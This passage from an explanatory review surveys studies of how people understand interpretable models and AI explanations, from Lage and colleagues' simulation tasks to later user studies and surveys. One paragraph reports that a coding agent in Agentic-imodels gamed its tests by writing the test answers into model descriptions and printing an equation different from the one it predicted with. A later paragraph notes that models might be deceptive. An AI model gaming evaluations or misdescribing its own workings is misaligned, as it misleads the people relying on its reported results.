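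Lage and colleagues concluded from the failed pilot and the importance of the eventual task that interpretability studies should use the people who will use the model, who are likely to know the task better and be more patient. Their own participants were patient enough for a dozen quizzes but were not mushroom pickers, so they met only part of this standard.

### Asking less of people

*Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) asks people whether a feature belongs to a concept instead of timing them, which would take much more effort. The method builds concepts from detailed records, such as the codes in a patient's history. A clinician might start the concept "anxiety" with one feature, such as a diagnosis of generalized anxiety. The algorithm then proposes further features, such as a prescription for lorazepam, and the clinician accepts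 or rejects each one. The algorithm chooses features that would improve the predictions and that resemble those already accepted. The final model predicts from the concepts alone.

This method maximizes accuracy and requires the user's approval, whereas the 2018 search maximized ease of use and required accuracy to pass a threshold. Users also supply concepts they already know, which avoids the arbitrary names that may have slowed people down in the alien experiments.

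Lage and Doshi-Velez tried the method on restaurant reviews and on the records of patients with depression, where the model predicted who would receive a certain type of antipsychotic. After ten proposals per concept, the learned concepts matched the intended ones for 78% of cases in the psychiatric data, compared with 65% for the best rival method. The model predicted less accurately than a random forest, an ensemble of many decision trees, especially on the reviews, where its accuracy was 78% and the forest's was 94%. But the user in these experiments was a program that accepted any feature on a list the researchers had written. They acknowledge that they did not test the method extensively with people, so it is still unclear how reliably a clinician would judge the proposals.

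Other researchers have improved the first step of the 2018 method, which is to collect many accurate models. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds almost all the decision trees whose combined penalty for errors and leaves is close to the lowest possible. A user can then search these trees for one with another property, such as fairness. A simple loop is enough if a computer can calculate the property, but nobody can time people on thousands of trees, so a search like the one by Lage and colleagues would still be necessary. The penalty also uses the number of leaves as a proxy for how easily people can follow a tree, and could exclude the longer trees that some doctors prefer.

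Simulated users can reduce the number of tests on real ones. In *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, Liao, Belo and colleagues (2026) adjusted the size of the keys on a virtual-reality keyboard to suit each person. They too used a Gaussian process, but first trained the rule that picks the next design on synthetic typists. With 12 real people and ten rounds each, their method beat one of two rivals in round 2 and both in round 3, but there was no significant difference between the methods over the whole experiment. The synthetic typists relied on Fitts' law, a well-tested formula for how long it takes to reach a target of a given size and distance, and there is no equivalent for reading a decision tree. The seconds per line and per chunk measured in the alien experiments would be a start, but they differed too much between the two experiments.

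In *ConSim* (2025), Poché and others had language models do the simulation task in place of people, to compare explanations on a much larger scale, while stressing that this does not replace studies with real humans. A follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), found that language models could often do well without explanations, which is a serious problem for this method. The researchers chose test cases so that the model under study was right on half and wrong on half. A language model that always gave the true answer would therefore match the studied model's predictions 50% of the time. On several datasets, language models matched more than 70% when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. Adding explanations changed their answers little. The researchers also tried hiding the category names to force the language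 models to use the explanations, but then a useless explanation that revealed the names scored best.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, optimized models against such tests. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote a prediction program to make it accurate and to help a language model answer questions about it from a printed description. Nine runs produced 467 models, whereas Lage and colleagues tested ten trees per run. Many of the new models did well on questions that the agent had not seen. Others scored highly because the agent had written the answers to the test questions into the description. Some of the best models printed a simplified equation but predicted with a more detailed one, so a reader could follow the description perfectly and still get the prediction slightly wrong. Singh and colleagues built the tests for AI agents that analyse data, and say it is unclear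 how well the scores reflect what humans can follow.

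## Later tests with real decisions, and surveys of the field

After the alien experiments, Lage and colleagues suggested that future studies could use the simulation task alone. But participants made no decisions of their own in any of their tasks. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested whether results from a simplified task carry over to such decisions. They name Lage and colleagues' simulation task as an example of the practice they question.

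### Predicting the AI's answer or giving one's own

Buçinca and colleagues ran two online experiments. In both, participants saw 24 pictures of plates of food, along with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. The researchers made the AI wrong on a quarter of the plates. For half the plates, the explanation was four pictures of plates that the AI treated as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI recognised, so a participant could notice, for instance, that it had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

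In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 other people answered the question about fat themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI: similar plates | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: similar plates | Own decision: ingredients |
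|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the similar plates, while people who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists. Yet the second group rejected the AI's wrong answers more often when shown the similar plates, so choosing the explanation they preferred would have made them worse at catching mistakes.

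The evidence about accuracy is weaker than the evidence about preferences. The simplified task did not favour the wrong explanation, since people predicted 64% of the AI's answers correctly with either kind. Accuracy in the decision task as a whole did not differ significantly either. The reported rates work out at about 74% correct with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists. They are close because the AI was right on most plates, and on those plates people did about equally well with both kinds of explanation. The two kinds differed when the AI was wrong, and the simplified task did not show this.

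Explanations helped overall. People answered 46% of questions correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone, and 74% with explanations as well. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did no better than they would have by always accepting its answer.

Buçinca and colleagues think that attention explains the difference between the tasks. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but when making a decision they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people, mostly graduate students, made the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the simplified task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants study them. This is only weak evidence, because the group was small and differed from the online participants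 in other ways. The main online results are more reliable, because the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

Lage and colleagues could partly answer this criticism. They had left the link between response times and finding errors to later work. They also compared simpler and more complex versions of one kind of model, whereas Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation, which people may use differently. Shorter decision sets could still lead to better decisions even if a simplified task cannot show whether pictures are better than lists.

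### Catching a model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the complexity of a linear regression model. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw how much the model added or subtracted for each feature, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions almost always agreed.

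In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what their model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Following the predictions would have helped, since the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments. The researchers had recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one.

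The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see that amount corrected the prediction less than people with a black box. The result was the same in the second experiment, where the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. This time, people who saw the model's workings corrected its mistakes about as well as the others. The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers had kept people in the earlier experiments from noticing the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned half of the participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the workings again did worse than the others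 when neither group was warned, but there was no significant difference when both were.

There may be another reason why a model that is easy to simulate can be hard to correct. In a pilot study, people who had seen the workings of the two-feature model gave estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had absorbed the model's prices for bathrooms and floor space. People who have done this understand the model in a sense, but they may not notice when its price for bathrooms is too high.

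These experiments support Lage and colleagues' reply in one respect. Among the people who saw a model's workings, those shown eight features were worse both at simulating the model and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments. So the simulation task ranked the two visible models in the same order as the real decisions, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. The simulation task did not predict who would catch mistakes, and the number of features seemed to make little difference to catching them. Similarly, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affects people's ability to pick the more accurate model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that decision trees, rule lists or expert users might give different results.

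### Which explanations help people predict a model

The rules about aliens were the whole model, so a careful participant could always work out the right answer. But an explanation of a neural network leaves out most of the network, and may not help people predict its output at all. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics. The networks predicted whether film reviews were positive, or whether people in census records earned more than $50,000 a year.

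Each student predicted a network's answers twice, first without explanations and then with them. In one version of the test, the explanations were for examples other than those being predicted, so they could not reveal the answer. In another, students saw an input and the network's answer, then predicted the network's answer to an altered version of the input. Hase and Bansal also chose examples on which the network was right half the time, as Poché and colleagues later did.

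Two improvements stood out in the 2,166 responses. *LIME*, a method that lists the most influential features with a weight for each, raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by between 1 and 18 points. But Hase and Bansal report 20 such comparisons, and neither result would remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. The intervals are also wide, so some of the other methods could be useful even though the experiment didn't detect it.

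One example shows how an explanation can be correct and still not help. The network had judged a review positive, and according to the explanation, the word "bittersweet" was enough to guarantee that judgment. The researchers then replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others. Because "bittersweet" was gone, students could not tell from the explanation whether the network's answer would change. The answer did change, and only 7 of 13 students predicted this correctly after seeing explanations of various kinds.

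Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the network's answer. Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated, but did not clearly improve predictions. On the film reviews, a rating one point higher on the seven-point scale went with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points. This supports Lage and colleagues' warning against simply asking people how easy a model is to use. Even so, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats a positive correlation between simulation scores and people's judgments of usefulness as established, and uses a trained model instead of human participants.

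Language models can explain their answers in words, and these explanations can be tested in the same way. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim and gives the reason that all aquatic animals do. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the second answer is true. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design to such explanations, with both people and language models making the predictions.

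In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), language models rather than people made the predictions. The explanations that two models gave by default did not help the predictors. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, their explanations helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often false. The experiment cannot show whether people would be misled in the same way, but it is a reason to include people with different levels of expertise in such tests.

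### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested a test with people. The researchers read these 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported such a test.

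The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The search terms included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a common name for such a test. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues counted. The share also depends on which papers are included. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five tested their methods on users. But human testing is still uncommon. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their count were too low by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would include a test with people.

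Many of the tests that researchers do run are poor. In 13 of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, the researchers did not say how many people took part. Some researchers had only two or three experts try their method, and others asked little more than whether people found it explainable. Pičulin and colleagues report that most user studies lack a comparison with a baseline or with *placebo explanations*, which look like explanations but carry no useful information. Without a placebo, researchers cannot tell whether people benefited from the information in an explanation or merely from having one. In most studies, the participants and tasks also bore little resemblance to real users and applications. The alien experiments had clear comparisons between conditions, but they share this last weakness, since the researchers deliberately chose an unrealistic setting.

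Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue in a 2026 conference paper, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often generate them and then discard them. If so, a test that requires participants to use the explanation will overstate its value, as Buçinca and colleagues' account of attention would also predict.

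### Choosing between equally good solutions

*Unpacking Interpretability* (Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent parallel to the 2018 search for an easily followed model. This preregistered study with 73 participants tested which of several equally good solutions to a packing problem people find easiest to understand. The task was to fit items of different sizes into bins, using as much space as possible, much as a hospital might divide patients among nurses.

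Suppose two nurses have 10 and 8 hours, and five patients need 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1 hours of care. A simple rule is to start with the nurse who has the most time and keep adding the patient who needs the most hours that still fit. The first nurse then gets the patients who need 7 and 3 hours, and the second gets the rest. Giving the first nurse the patients who need 5, 3 and 2 hours also fills both schedules, but it doesn't follow the rule.

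Participants saw pairs of such solutions and said which was easier to understand. They tended to prefer solutions that were close to the simple rule, had simple contents in each bin, and were displayed with the bins and items in order of size. An increase of one standard deviation in complexity lowered the odds that people would choose a solution by 27% for distance from the rule, 21% for bin contents and 31% for display order. Together, though, these measures explained only about 8% of the variation in choices.

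Response times were less consistent. In an exploratory study, also with 73 people, people chose faster when the two solutions differed more on any of the three properties. In the preregistered study, this held only for closeness to the simple rule, and people were just 4% faster for each standard deviation of difference. As with the alien experiments, the second study would have changed what a designer concluded from the first.

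Pegler and colleagues suggest using such properties to break ties between equally good solutions. Unlike an ordinary regularizer, a tie-break does not reduce accuracy. But participants in the study only said which solution was easier to understand, and never had to use one. The results on food and film reviews are a reason to check whether people also perform better with the solutions they prefer.

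### Kim's work on learning from AI

Kim later studied whether people can learn something new from a model. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, with Kim as last author, looked for ideas in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that another AI could learn from and that carried information missing from human games, then picked chess positions to illustrate each one.

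Four leading grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then solved new positions based on the same ideas. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set. However, on an idea that involved valuing space over material, one player found AlphaZero's move before the teaching but not in a new position afterwards.

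The study tested only four players and compared them only with their own earlier scores, so practice or easier positions could account for some of the improvement. Schut and colleagues are slightly more cautious in the 2025 journal version, where they write that the results "suggest" an improvement. They wrote "show" in the preprint.

Matching AlphaZero's move resembles the simulation task, but AlphaZero is so much stronger than any human that its move is usually also the one a player should make. In the apartment task, a person who matched the model perfectly would have repeated its mistakes. The chess study also measured what people retained. Participants in the alien experiments had the rules in front of them throughout, but the grandmasters had to apply an idea to a position they had not seen, and they were not judged on speed.

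In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should teach people about itself through conversation. The model would keep track of what a person knows and misunderstands, and adapt its explanations to suit. They value the resulting understanding for its own sake as well as for uses such as debugging. They concede that the approach may miss important behaviour, and that methods which inspect a model's internals may be better for high-stakes uses, especially if the model might be deceptive.

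Kim and colleagues suggest measuring what someone has learned by having them predict how the model will rate new examples. For instance, someone who has learned from a model that it favors flowery language could predict which new answers it will rate highly. They compare this to simulation. When the model's own answer is unavailable, they suggest measuring performance on a real task, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up. They expect language models to be useful, cheap stand-ins for people while researchers develop a method, but they still call measures of the final task critical, citing the 2017 position paper.

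They also expect such conversations to be hard to evaluate, because each person's replies change the explanation that follows. Two people asking about the same model could receive quite different explanations. In the alien experiments, everyone in a given condition worked with rules of the same structure, so the researchers could compare their times.
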